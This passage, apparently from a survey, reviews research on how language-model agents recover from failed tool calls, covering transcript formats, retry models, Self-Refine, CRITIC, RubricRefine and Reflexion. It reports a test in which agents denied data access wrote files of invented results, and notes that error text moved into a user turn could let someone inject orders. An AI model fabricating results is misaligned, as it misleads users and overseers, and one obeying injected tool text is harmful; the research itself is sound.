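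To see whether this mattered in practice, Gumaan ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 24 office tasks with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. In the table, a repeat is a failed call identical to an earlier failed call in the same run. A loop is a run that reached the step limit after repeating a call.

| Record of the failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that were repeats | Runs ending in a loop |
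|---|---|---|---|
| Call and error | 10 of 24 | 31% | 29% |
| Call and error, with "do not repeat" | 14 of 24 | 24% | 17% |
| Description only | 8 of 24 | 16% | 8% |
| Attempt deleted | 8 of 24 | 80% | 67% |
| Call and error, string banned | 10 of 24 | 8% | 12% |
| Description only, string banned | 8 of 24 | 7% | 4% |

The paper's results, given here, do not show that the description raised success or that the instruction increased repetition, although the paper claims both in one passage.

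Deletion did worst because the model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Removing the failed call restores the transcript that led to it, so the model writes the same call again. With random sampling, a second attempt from the same transcript could produce a different call.

The ban cut repeats from 31% to 8%, but the agent solved 10 tasks with or without it. In one task that it failed both ways, the agent had to save a converted distance to a file. It wrote the same faulty call five times under the ordinary record, while under the ban it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. About 18% of the model's actions were prose where the harness expected a call, and changing how failures are recorded will not fix that.

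With the instruction, by contrast, the model solved four more tasks, a gain of 17 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 33), but did not clearly repeat fewer calls. Gumaan offers no firm explanation. Because the runs covered one model and 24 tasks, they are better evidence about repetition than about success.

### Five ways to deliver the same error

Woo and colleagues studied larger models and asked more broadly whether the model takes the right next action, which may be to repeat the call, correct it or stop. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all with greedy decoding.

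A chat model reads the transcript as a series of messages, or turns, each labelled as coming from the user, the model or a tool. An error normally arrives in a tool message. Woo and colleagues added up to two pieces of text. A *note* restates the failed call, its arguments and the error. *Guidance* is one sentence that gives the right next action for that kind of error. They named five forms of delivery:

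| Form | Failed call and error | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None |
| C1 | Kept | Guidance at the end of the tool message |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance, usually at the end of the user's earlier message |
| C3 | Kept | Note and guidance in a new user turn after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance in a new user turn |

C2 and C4 differ from Gumaan's description because the note still contains the failed call's arguments. The guidance also contains the answer, so the scores for C1 to C4 measure how well models follow that guidance in each position, not how well they can diagnose an error alone.

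The first study used 60 invented scenarios, such as flight and parcel lookups, and six models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. With the ordinary record, C0, five of the six models repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary errors, although repeating it was the right action. The same five corrected between 2% and 80% of fixable errors. With C2, every model took the right action for at least 98% of each kind of error. The position of the guidance also mattered, since C2 outperformed C1 in four of the six models even though both gave the same guidance.

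With C2, five of the models correctly stopped after an unrecoverable error and told the user, but Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool in all 60 cases. Adding "Do not call any tool again." made no difference. When the researchers left the failed exchange in place and added a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

In a second study, on new scenarios, the new turn worked for Llama-3.1-8B only if the failed exchange was kept. The model stopped in 98% of cases with C3, which keeps the exchange, but never with C4, which adds the same turn and removes the exchange. The larger Llama-3.3-70B did not need the new turn. It stopped in 95% of cases without any intervention (C0) and 100% with C3, but in only 2% when the failed call was removed (C2).

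Across all error types, C3 beat C2 by 3.9 percentage points in the seven smaller models and 5.3 points in the six larger ones. Without the two Llama models just described, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points. C3 is a good default because it avoids a serious failure in one family of models. For most of the others the choice hardly matters, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with C3.

Woo and colleagues tested real transcripts, which are longer and messier. They took 30 points from six sessions of Qwen Code, an open coding agent, and inserted three kinds of error at each. A model with 35 billion parameters took the right action in about 21% of cases with C0, 51% with C2 and 56% with C3. A model with 27 billion did so in about 23%, 46% and 58%. Adding guidance helped both models a lot, but the advantage of C3 over C2 is uncertain. If answers that mixed the right call with other calls count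 as wrong, that advantage shrinks from 12.2 to 6.7 percentage points in the second model, which could be chance.

### Effects on whole tasks

In these two studies the researchers knew what kind of error they had inserted, but a working system has to recognise it. Woo and colleagues therefore built C3 into an inference engine, the software that runs the model, with rules that classify errors from their text. They compared the engine with this layer on and off.

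On ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail*, the layer raised the pass rate after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two models of 32 and 70 billion. Nearly all of the smaller models' gain came from temporary faults, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. To pass a ToolMaze task with a permanent fault, a model only has to stop making calls after the failure, so part of the larger models' gain comes from stopping more reliably rather than completing more tasks.

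The rules attached the right guidance to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance to 3.9%, and none to the rest. The researchers compared this layer with a harness that chose guidance according to the exact fault it had inserted and put that guidance in the tool message. The harness beat the layer by 16.8 points in the smaller models and 18.5 in the larger ones, even though the tool message had been the weaker position in the earlier studies. Identifying the fault correctly seems to help more than putting the guidance in the best position, although the two systems also differed in how many errors they covered.

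The layer had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, Kraishan's benchmark of 24 longer tasks. The score changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Loud/Quiet scores the final state after several turns, but the layer changes one decision, so a better next step may not change the outcome.

The layer's clearest practical benefit appeared in a small test with Qwen Code. The agent had to fetch data, write a result file and run tests, but the data service refused every request because the agent had no access token. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each attempted six such tasks. With the layer on, the agent reported the access problem in all 12 runs, made one request per run and never wrote a result file. With it off, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in 5, including 2 in which it also reported the problem. The sample is tiny,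 but the difference matters because inventing data after a refusal is a much worse error than an extra retry.

C3 copies text from a tool into a user turn, where models tend to give instructions more authority. This creates a security risk, because someone who controls the tool's error messages could use them to give the agent orders. Woo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it.

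### A model of retries after a failure

The experiments so far follow one call or one task. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives a simple mathematical model of what a failure left in the transcript could cost over several attempts. A task needs *T* tool calls in a row, and one wrong call ruins the attempt. On the first attempt each call fails with probability *e*₀. After a failed attempt, the transcript contains the failure and the rate rises to *e*₁. The chance of completing one attempt is then

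*p*₀ = (1 − *e*₀)ᵀ at first, and *p*₁ = (1 − *e*₁)ᵀ after a failure.

The agent fails all *K* attempts only if it fails the first one and then each of the *K* − 1 later ones. So

*P*(success within *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹

This is a shorter form of Yang's formula, and it is correct under these assumptions. For a task with *T* = 10, *e*₀ = 0.02 and *e*₁ = 0.142, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817. The second succeeds with probability 0.858¹⁰ = 0.216, so the contaminated retry recovers only about a fifth of the failures. The chance of success within two attempts is 1 − 0.183 × 0.784, or about 86%. If the second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first and independent of it, the chance would be 1 − 0.183², or about 97%.

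Other parts of the paper are less reliable. Two proofs reverse an inequality between *p*₀ and *p*₁, or between their logarithms, although the main conclusion, that clean restarts beat contaminated ones, still follows. The formula for an ideal number of steps is wrong because fewer steps are always better in this model. For a fixed total of calls, shorter tasks succeed more often on each attempt and leave room for more attempts.

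The evidence for a large rise in the error rate is also weak. In the example, *e*₁ is 7.1 times *e*₀. Yang derived this ratio from a commercial coding agent that fixed 76.1% of a set of software issues on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have fixed 98.6% within three. Yang chose *p*₁ to reproduce the 81.2%, so the close fit is not evidence, and then assumed eight steps per task to calculate the ratio.

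A simpler explanation is that some issues are too hard for the agent, however often it tries. Yang's comparison with two other agents supports this. Those agents started afresh each time, with no failed attempt in the transcript, and fell even further short of the prediction for independent attempts. One solved 49.5% of its issues within five attempts, against a predicted 86.7%, and the other solved 44.1%, against a predicted 79.0%. Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty, which could also explain much of the first gap.

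*The Cost of Failure* (2026) gives better evidence that failures in the transcript do harm, because it changed only the transcript, partway through a task. Adding one invalid call and its error lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and adding three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Adding neutral turns of the same length also lowered it, but by less. Deleting the latest failure raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. These effects are much smaller than a sevenfold rise in the error rate would suggest.

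### Keep, rewrite or delete

Developers have received contradictory advice about whether to keep failed calls in the transcript. According to Woo and colleagues, Yichao Ji of the agent company Manus argued in 2025 that failed actions should stay so that the model has the evidence and stops repeating them. Ji also recommended adding to the transcript without changing earlier entries, because a server can then reuse its earlier computation. Yang advises clearing the transcript before every retry. Gumaan advises keeping the diagnosis but removing the call, or blocking the failed string.

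Model size explains part of the disagreement. Woo and colleagues calculated corrective gain for most of their models and found a positive average, where Gumaan had found a negative one. The gain averaged +0.45 nats per token in their smaller group of models and +0.52 in the larger group, so the record usually made the failed call less likely, though in about 12% of cases it made a repeat more likely. Gumaan had fitted a line through the six small models that reached zero at 38 billion parameters, and warned against relying on it. The warning was sound, since Woo and colleagues' smaller group has a positive average and starts at 3 billion parameters.

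Size may not be the whole explanation, because the failed calls also differed. Gumaan's were deliberate mistakes that the models were unlikely to write, while many of Woo and colleagues' were sensible calls that failed because of a dropped connection or a missing permission. A model would probably have written those sensible calls anyway, so their probability had little room to rise. A positive gain is also not always good, because the agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection.

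The decoding method matters more when the failed call is deleted. Yang's argument for a clean restart assumes that the model samples its next attempt at random. With greedy decoding, the model repeats the same call when given the same transcript, which is why deletion produced the most repeats in Gumaan's runs. The deletions in *The Cost of Failure* could still help because the removed failures were not necessarily the most recent steps, so the remaining transcript may have differed from the one that led to them.

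A clean transcript may not help even when the model's output is sampled randomly. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna on four hard programming tasks at a temperature of 0.7, so its output varied between runs. In half the runs, if the model sent three invalid tool calls in a row, the harness discarded the conversation, kept the files and gave a fresh copy of the model the original task with a summary of the changes. None of these 20 runs succeeded, compared with 1 of 20 without the reset. They also cost 57% more, because the ordinary runs usually ended after the invalid calls while the reset ones continued to the limit. The reset was not a full restart, since any bad edits stayed in the files.

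Rewriting has some support beyond Gumaan's tests. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong draft solutions to reasoning problems before asking for an answer. On difficult science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% without a draft and 16.9% with a wrong one. When the model first planned its own approach and kept only the useful steps of the draft, it scored 43.7%. The method needs at least twice as much computation and did not recover the full score in every test.

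For models below about 2 billion parameters, the best-supported choice is to replace the failed call with a short description that keeps any information needed for the correction. For open models of 3 billion and above, the best-supported choice is to keep the failed exchange and add guidance in a new turn. Deleting an attempt makes sense only if something else will be different next time, such as random sampling or new information in the prompt. Ji's point about saved computation remains untested. C3 required slightly more recomputation than C2 at the step after the failure, and Woo and colleagues did not measure later steps.

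### Evidence from stronger models

No published measurement of corrective gain covers the leading commercial models. Measuring it requires the probability a model assigns to an exact string, which their interfaces usually do not provide. Other experiments show how these models behave after errors, but most test reasoning rather than tool calls.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models, including larger ones, made more mistakes on later steps of a long task when their earlier steps contained more mistakes. Writing out reasoning before answering may help more than increasing model size. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites experiments in which this "thinking" mode removed the effect in Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

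Most of the open reasoning models that Cheng and colleagues tested did worse when shown a wrong draft than with no draft, even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. The researchers also compared the structure of solutions to an arithmetic puzzle and found that answers written after seeing the wrong draft were closer to it than answers written without it.

A wrong draft hurt the strongest models in that study much less. Averaged over four small sets of competition mathematics problems, one wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 50.7% to 17.5%, but GPT-5's only from 86.0% to 83.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 95.8% to 94.0%. Cheng and colleagues told every model to check the draft before using it, much as an error message gives an agent a reason to doubt its last call.

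Without such a warning, even strong models can perform much worse. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) left wrong answers in the conversation without marking them as wrong. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, partly because the models repeated the wrong answers. The closest equivalent for an agent is a silent failure, where the wrong call stays in the transcript and looks like a success.

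Tool-calling agents built on newer models still repeat calls. According to *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash often repeated the same call after an error or an empty result. On two question-answering datasets, it repeated at least one call in 30% to 45% of tasks when it chose one call at a time, compared with 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned its calls in advance. These figures count all repeated calls, whether or not the first one failed.

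Repeating a failed call is sometimes correct, however. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) made 15% of actions fail at random with a timeout, so the sensible response was to try the same action again. Claude Sonnet 5 did so immediately in 71.8% of cases. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro eventually repeated the action in 58.6% and 59.4% of cases, respectively. GPT-OSS-20B never retried immediately. A harness that blocks every repeat of a failed call would prevent the stronger models from making these retries, so it should allow retries after temporary errors when repeating the call is safe.

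## Self-Refine: the model criticises and rewrites its own draft

An error message arrives only after a call has failed, and many wrong calls never produce one. In Self-Refine, the model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, using only the information it already has. An agent can do this before it runs a tool, so the method could catch a call that is well-formed but wrong before it takes effect. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for writing, programming and mathematics, and other researchers later tried it on tool calls.

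### The algorithm

Self-Refine uses a single model, *M*, with three prompts: *G* to generate a draft, *F* to give feedback and *R* to refine the draft. Each prompt includes a few worked examples. Let *x* be the task, *yₜ* the draft after *t* rewrites and *fₜ* the feedback on that draft, and let ‖ mean that one text follows another.

1. Write a draft: *y*₀ = *M*(*G* ‖ *x*)
2. Criticise the latest draft: *fₜ* = *M*(*F* ‖ *x* ‖ *yₜ*)
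3. If the stopping rule, stop(*fₜ*, *t*), is met, return *yₜ*.
4. Otherwise rewrite, *yₜ₊₁* = *M*(*R* ‖ *x* ‖ *y*₀ ‖ *f*₀ ‖ … ‖ *yₜ* ‖ *fₜ*), and go back to step 2.

The feedback prompt contains the task and the latest draft but nothing from earlier rounds. The rewriting prompt includes every draft and criticism so far, so it grows each round. Madaan and colleagues kept this history so that the model would not repeat old mistakes, though Gumaan's results suggest that very small models may copy them instead.

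The examples in *F* show feedback that points to a specific phrase and proposes a specific change. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, at most four in the original study, or when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score.

To apply this to a tool input, suppose a user asks whether the council in a town called Eastmere decided this year to repair the Mill Street bridge. Before the agent searches the web, it might produce:

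- *y*₀: `Mill Street bridge`
- *f*₀: The query leaves out the town and the council's decision. Add both.
- *y*₁: `Eastmere council decision Mill Street bridge`
- *f*₁: The council may have discussed the bridge in other years. Add 2026.
- *y*₂: `Eastmere council decision Mill Street bridge 2026`
- *f*₂: No changes needed.

After six model calls, the harness sends *y*₂ to the search engine. The model could find both faults by comparing the query with the user's question. But if the local newspapers call the bridge the Iron Bridge, the model can't learn that from the prompt and will probably approve a query that misses their articles.

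### Results in 2023

Madaan and colleagues compared Self-Refine with a single draft from the same model on seven tasks. The table gives the score before and after.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
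| Making code readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Mathematics | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Using all of 20–30 given words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

The average gain was about 20 points, but it combines different kinds of score. The mathematics row gives the share of problems solved. The dialogue row gives the share of comparisons that each version won, so each pair of scores adds up to 100, and two equally good versions would score 50 each. The researchers themselves were the human judges, but they did not know which method had produced each text.

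Self-Refine barely improved mathematics results because the model rarely detected its own mistakes. About a quarter of the solutions were wrong, but ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of all solutions, which must include at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

To test how much the feedback mattered, the researchers replaced it with a generic instruction, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or had the model rewrite with no feedback at all. In the code-speed task, ChatGPT optimised 23.9% of programs with one draft, 24.8% with rewriting alone, 26.0% with generic feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback. Feedback mattered much more in sentiment reversal, where the model scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

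The researchers also read 35 cases from mathematics and code optimisation in which Self-Refine had failed. In 33% of them the feedback misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. Only 6% came from a bad rewrite after good feedback.

### The critic's blind spots

The main objection to Self-Refine is that the same model, with the same information, writes both the draft and the criticism. If it misunderstood the question while writing, it may well misunderstand it again while checking. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having the model answer, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. The paper compared this with a version used in earlier studies, which stopped once the model's answer matched the correct one.

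| Model and test | One answer | Two rounds, no outside feedback | Stop when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

A stopping rule that uses the correct answer makes almost any method look good, but an agent at work has no such rule. Under this rule, the model never changes a right answer and gets another try at every wrong one. On a test with four options per question, a model that scored 76% could reach 84% by guessing at random among the other three options whenever its first answer was wrong.

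Without it, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The prompt was partly responsible, because it told the model to find problems with its answer, which implied that there were some. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its mathematics score fell from 91.5 to 91.0 after one round, compared with 88.0 under their default wording. None of the wordings they tried improved the score.

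Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the original Self-Refine tasks, in which the model had to write text using all of 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not make clear that every word was required, but the feedback step checked for missing words. With a clearer first prompt, ChatGPT covered 81.8% of the words in one draft, compared with the 67.0% Madaan and colleagues had reported after refinement. Applying Self-Refine to these new drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. These results support Anthropic's advice to write fuller tool descriptions.

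### What a second pass gains and loses

Whether revision helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for this. Let *A* be the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *r* − *A* × *h*

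Suppose revision corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 20 points and loses 2.5. A model that starts at 90% gains 4 points and loses 4.5, so it ends up slightly worse. Strong models therefore need to make right answers wrong at a very low rate for revision to help.

Zhang measured these rates in 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on a reading test, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Some models improved greatly, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 17.4% to 43.0% in mathematics even though revision made 19.1% of its right answers wrong. But 17.4% is far below the scores usually reported for that model on this test, so the second pass may have made up for a poor first prompt, as in the word-coverage task.

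### Checking against a tool or a rule

One reply to the objection is to give the critic new information. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, kept the loop of criticism and rewriting but let the model use a tool while criticising. In the notation above, the feedback becomes

*fₜ* = *M*(*F* ‖ *x* ‖ *yₜ* ‖ *oₜ*)

where *oₜ* is the tool's output. For a factual question, the model searches the web for evidence about its answer. For a mathematics program, it reads the interpreter's result or error.

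On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, rose by 7.7 points with the search engine and by 2.3 points without it. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with search and nothing without it. ChatGPT scored 8.2 points lower when it searched while composing its answer than when it answered first and then checked, so web access alone does not explain the gain.

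The interpreter made less difference. ChatGPT's score on school mathematics rose from 72.5 to 78.2 with the interpreter's output and to 77.0 without it. CRITIC also greatly reduced offensive text, but the same toxicity scorer supplied the feedback and graded the results, so that test is weak evidence about criticism in general.

In the bridge example, the critic could run the query, see from the results that local newspapers write "Iron Bridge", and use that name in the next query. *Critic-R* (2026) contains prompts for a similar loop, in which a model judges the retrieved documents and, if they are inadequate, explains why and rewrites the query. This loop suits search because an extra query does no harm. An agent can't test a calendar booking by making it, but it can check the user's calendars first.

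Most developers of refinement systems now base the model's criticism on an outside signal, such as program execution or retrieval. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), almost every new system it covers does this.

Outside information is not always necessary, though. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on Boolean satisfiability, the task of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values can be very hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed answer clause by clause. A second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. Revision turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On the open-ended part of a hard reasoning test, where answers are generally harder to check, Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved only from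 80.9% to 82.3%.

Planning shows the same pattern. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), models planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The critic's prompt listed the conditions for each action and had the model check the plan one action at a time, keeping track of where the blocks were. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. The planning prompt also contained the rules, so the critic's prompt added only a procedure for using them.

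### Newer models and a comparison with people

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets them all. The models had five turns. In self-refinement, they received no feedback and could stop at any point. In guided refinement, they received the criteria their last answer had failed. The table gives the percentage of problems passed for four of the strongest models.

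| Model | First answer | Turn 5, self-refinement | Turn 5, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9 | 25.5 | 88.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |

The guided scores are probably much higher than ordinary feedback would produce. Lee and colleagues derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so a failed item can reveal part of the solution.

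In another test, Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without marking which items it had failed, and it reached 75.8%. They conclude that models can often fix a fault but struggle to identify it. That is plausible, but the checklist also contained requirements missing from the first prompt, the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found in Self-Refine. A first attempt with the checklist in the prompt would have been a useful control.

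Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared models with people. Both answered a question, saw their answer again and could revise it. The measure is *reflection gain*, the percentage change in the score from the first pass to the second:

reflection gain = (second score − first score) / |first score| × 100%

Film ratings are scored by error, and the gain is signed so that a positive value means improvement. The other tasks were matching a line of reasoning to a mathematics answer and working out the order of events.

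| | Film ratings | Mathematics | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | +17.8% | +6.0% | +4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.4% | +0.6% | −3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −29.2% | −1.7% | +2.2% |
| GPT-4o | −14.8% | −1.8% | 0.0% |

Tao and colleagues tested two newer models on the mathematics task only. GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1% and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%.

People had more room to improve than the models on two of the tasks. Their average film ratings started out less accurate than every model's, and even after revision were less accurate than the first attempts of four of the five main models. They also started below every model on the order of events. The prompt may also have hurt the models' results, because it asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. A more neutral prompt reduced the loss of accuracy on film ratings but did not remove it.

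The mathematics results complicate Lee and colleagues' conclusion. The five main models revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect errors to some extent, but their scores hardly changed. When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, GPT-4o corrected 33.4% of them, almost exactly what random guessing among the remaining three options would achieve, and DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3%. Knowing that an answer is wrong evidently helps much less than knowing which requirement it fails. Similarly, in Ray and Goyal's text games, rejecting a command helped little until the message also listed the valid ones.

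A model can improve its answer by rereading its own draft, because it may have failed to work out everything its prompt implies, and a second pass gives it more computation. For example, models improved by checking on satisfiability problems, even though the formula already contains everything needed to find an answer. This is a counterexample to Tao and colleagues' argument that rereading cannot reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer because the draft adds no information. Their argument would be true of a perfect reasoner.

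### Criticising tool calls before they run

In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) tested Self-Refine on programs that call several tools in sequence. They compared it with Self-Debugging, which runs the code and uses the result, and with their own method, RubricRefine. In RubricRefine, the model writes a checklist from the task and the tools' documentation, then marks each item as pass or fail and repairs the failures. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with up to five rounds for each method that revises.

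| Method | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3.6 27B | Mean of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 65 | 74 | 50 | 46 | 62 |
| Self-Refine | 60 | 71 | 71 | 67 | 64 |
| Self-Debugging | 75 | 79 | 65 | 76 | 74 |
| RubricRefine | 85 | 88 | 85 | 84 | 86 |

Self-Refine made five of the seven models worse. It helped only the two open models, Gemma and Qwen, which had the lowest starting scores. *ToolRM* (2025) also found a benefit for a weaker model. Criticism from an untrained reasoning model of the same size raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on function calls by 9.4 points.

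The checklist covers the choice of tool, the arguments, the form of the output and the source of each value passed between calls. In one example, a user wants a hotel with a gym but no pool, and the draft passes `-pool` to the booking tool as a preference. The tool does not support exclusions, but the call would run without an error. The model finds the mistake using the checklist and rewrites the program to request a gym, then filter out hotels with pools.

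Using a different model as the critic made almost no difference once there was a specific checklist, which narrows the blind-spot objection. When LeVine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write and apply the checklist for GPT-4.1's programs, the success rate was 86.1%, compared with 85.2% when GPT-4.1 checked its own work.

RubricRefine needs connections between calls to check and accurate documentation to check them against. It gave no clear improvement on a test made up mostly of single calls. When the documentation contained wrong parameter names, it did worse than the methods it had beaten, because its checklist enforced the wrong names.

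## Reflexion: written lessons carried into the next attempt

In Reflexion, the agent first completes a whole attempt at the task, so the model can use what the tools returned, unlike a critic that reads a tool call before it runs. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short text about what went wrong and what to change, and reads it before trying again. That text is a *reflection*, and a reflection that the harness stores for later attempts is a *lesson*. Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Reflexion* for household tasks, question answering and programming. It does not change the model's weights, unlike the methods that train models on reflections, which a later section covers.

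### Four parts and a loop

The *actor* is the model that attempts the task. In many of the original experiments it was a ReAct agent, which writes reasoning before each tool call. The *evaluator* judges the finished attempt, using a comparison with the known answer, a set of tests, a hand-written rule or another call to a model. After a failure, the *self-reflection model* receives the attempt, the verdict and any earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson. The *memory* holds only the most recent lessons, usually one to three, to limit the prompt's length.

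With a budget of *T* attempts, the loop runs like this:

```
lessons = []
repeat up to T times:
    reset the environment
    attempt = actor(task, lessons)
    verdict = evaluator(task, attempt)
    if verdict is "success":
        return attempt
    lesson = reflect(task, attempt, verdict, lessons)
    add lesson to lessons; drop the oldest if there are too many
report the failure to the user
```

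The published pseudocode joins its two conditions for continuing with "or", which would keep the loop running after a success. The method needs "and".

Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, ran Reflexion as a baseline on physics puzzles that an agent solves with simulation tools, and they give their full reflection prompt. In it, they tell Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write at most five sentences covering the strategy the agent followed, the specific reason it failed, with coordinates or collisions from the tool results, and one concrete thing to do differently. They also tell it not to repeat an earlier lesson.

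In Self-Refine, the model criticizes one draft and then rewrites it. Reflexion starts the task again, so a lesson can affect every tool call in the next attempt, including calls that were fine the first time. The judgment of whether an attempt succeeded also usually comes from outside the model, or at least from running something. In the programming version, the actor receives its previous program and the test results along with the lesson, so this version is close to Self-Debugging.

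Reflexion needs a task that the agent can start over. A simulated household is easy to reset, but if an agent has booked a meeting on the wrong day, someone has to delete the booking before the second attempt.

### How a lesson changes a later call

ALFWorld is a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands, each of which works like a tool call. In one of Shinn and colleagues' examples, the agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. It starts with the drawers, then goes to desk 1, which holds both a mug and the lamp. It takes the mug but overlooks the lamp and moves on to desk 2, which has no lamp. There it tries `use desklamp 1` twice, gets "Nothing happens" both times, and the attempt fails.

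The model writes in the lesson that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it will go there next time. The second attempt opens with `go to desk 1` instead of `go to drawer 1`. The agent takes the mug, writes `use desklamp 1` again, and the lamp turns on.

The call that first failed was written correctly both times. The lesson changed an earlier call, so the agent was at the right desk when it tried the lamp. A loop that only rewrites the failed call would have had difficulty fixing the problem, because "Nothing happens" doesn't indicate that the lamp is somewhere else.

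The lesson was useful for the lamp's location, but it misidentified the mistake. Shinn and colleagues present the order of the search as the mistake, but the agent also took the mug before using the lamp in the successful attempt.

### The 2023 results

On ALFWorld, the evaluator was a simple rule that ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. With lessons, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of learning, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that restarted without them. The agent without lessons stopped improving between its sixth and seventh attempts.

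The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-4 solved on the other tests. HotPotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the remaining tests are programming exercises.

| Test | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, agent searches Wikipedia | 39 | 51 |
| HotPotQA, agent receives the right passages | 68 | 80 |
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | 60.0 | 68.0 |
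| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetCode Hard, Python (40 problems) | 7.5 | 15.0 |

On HotPotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, which an agent in real use would not have. Agents without written lessons also got retries, but Shinn and colleagues report that these agents never solved a question they had failed the first time, even with random sampling.

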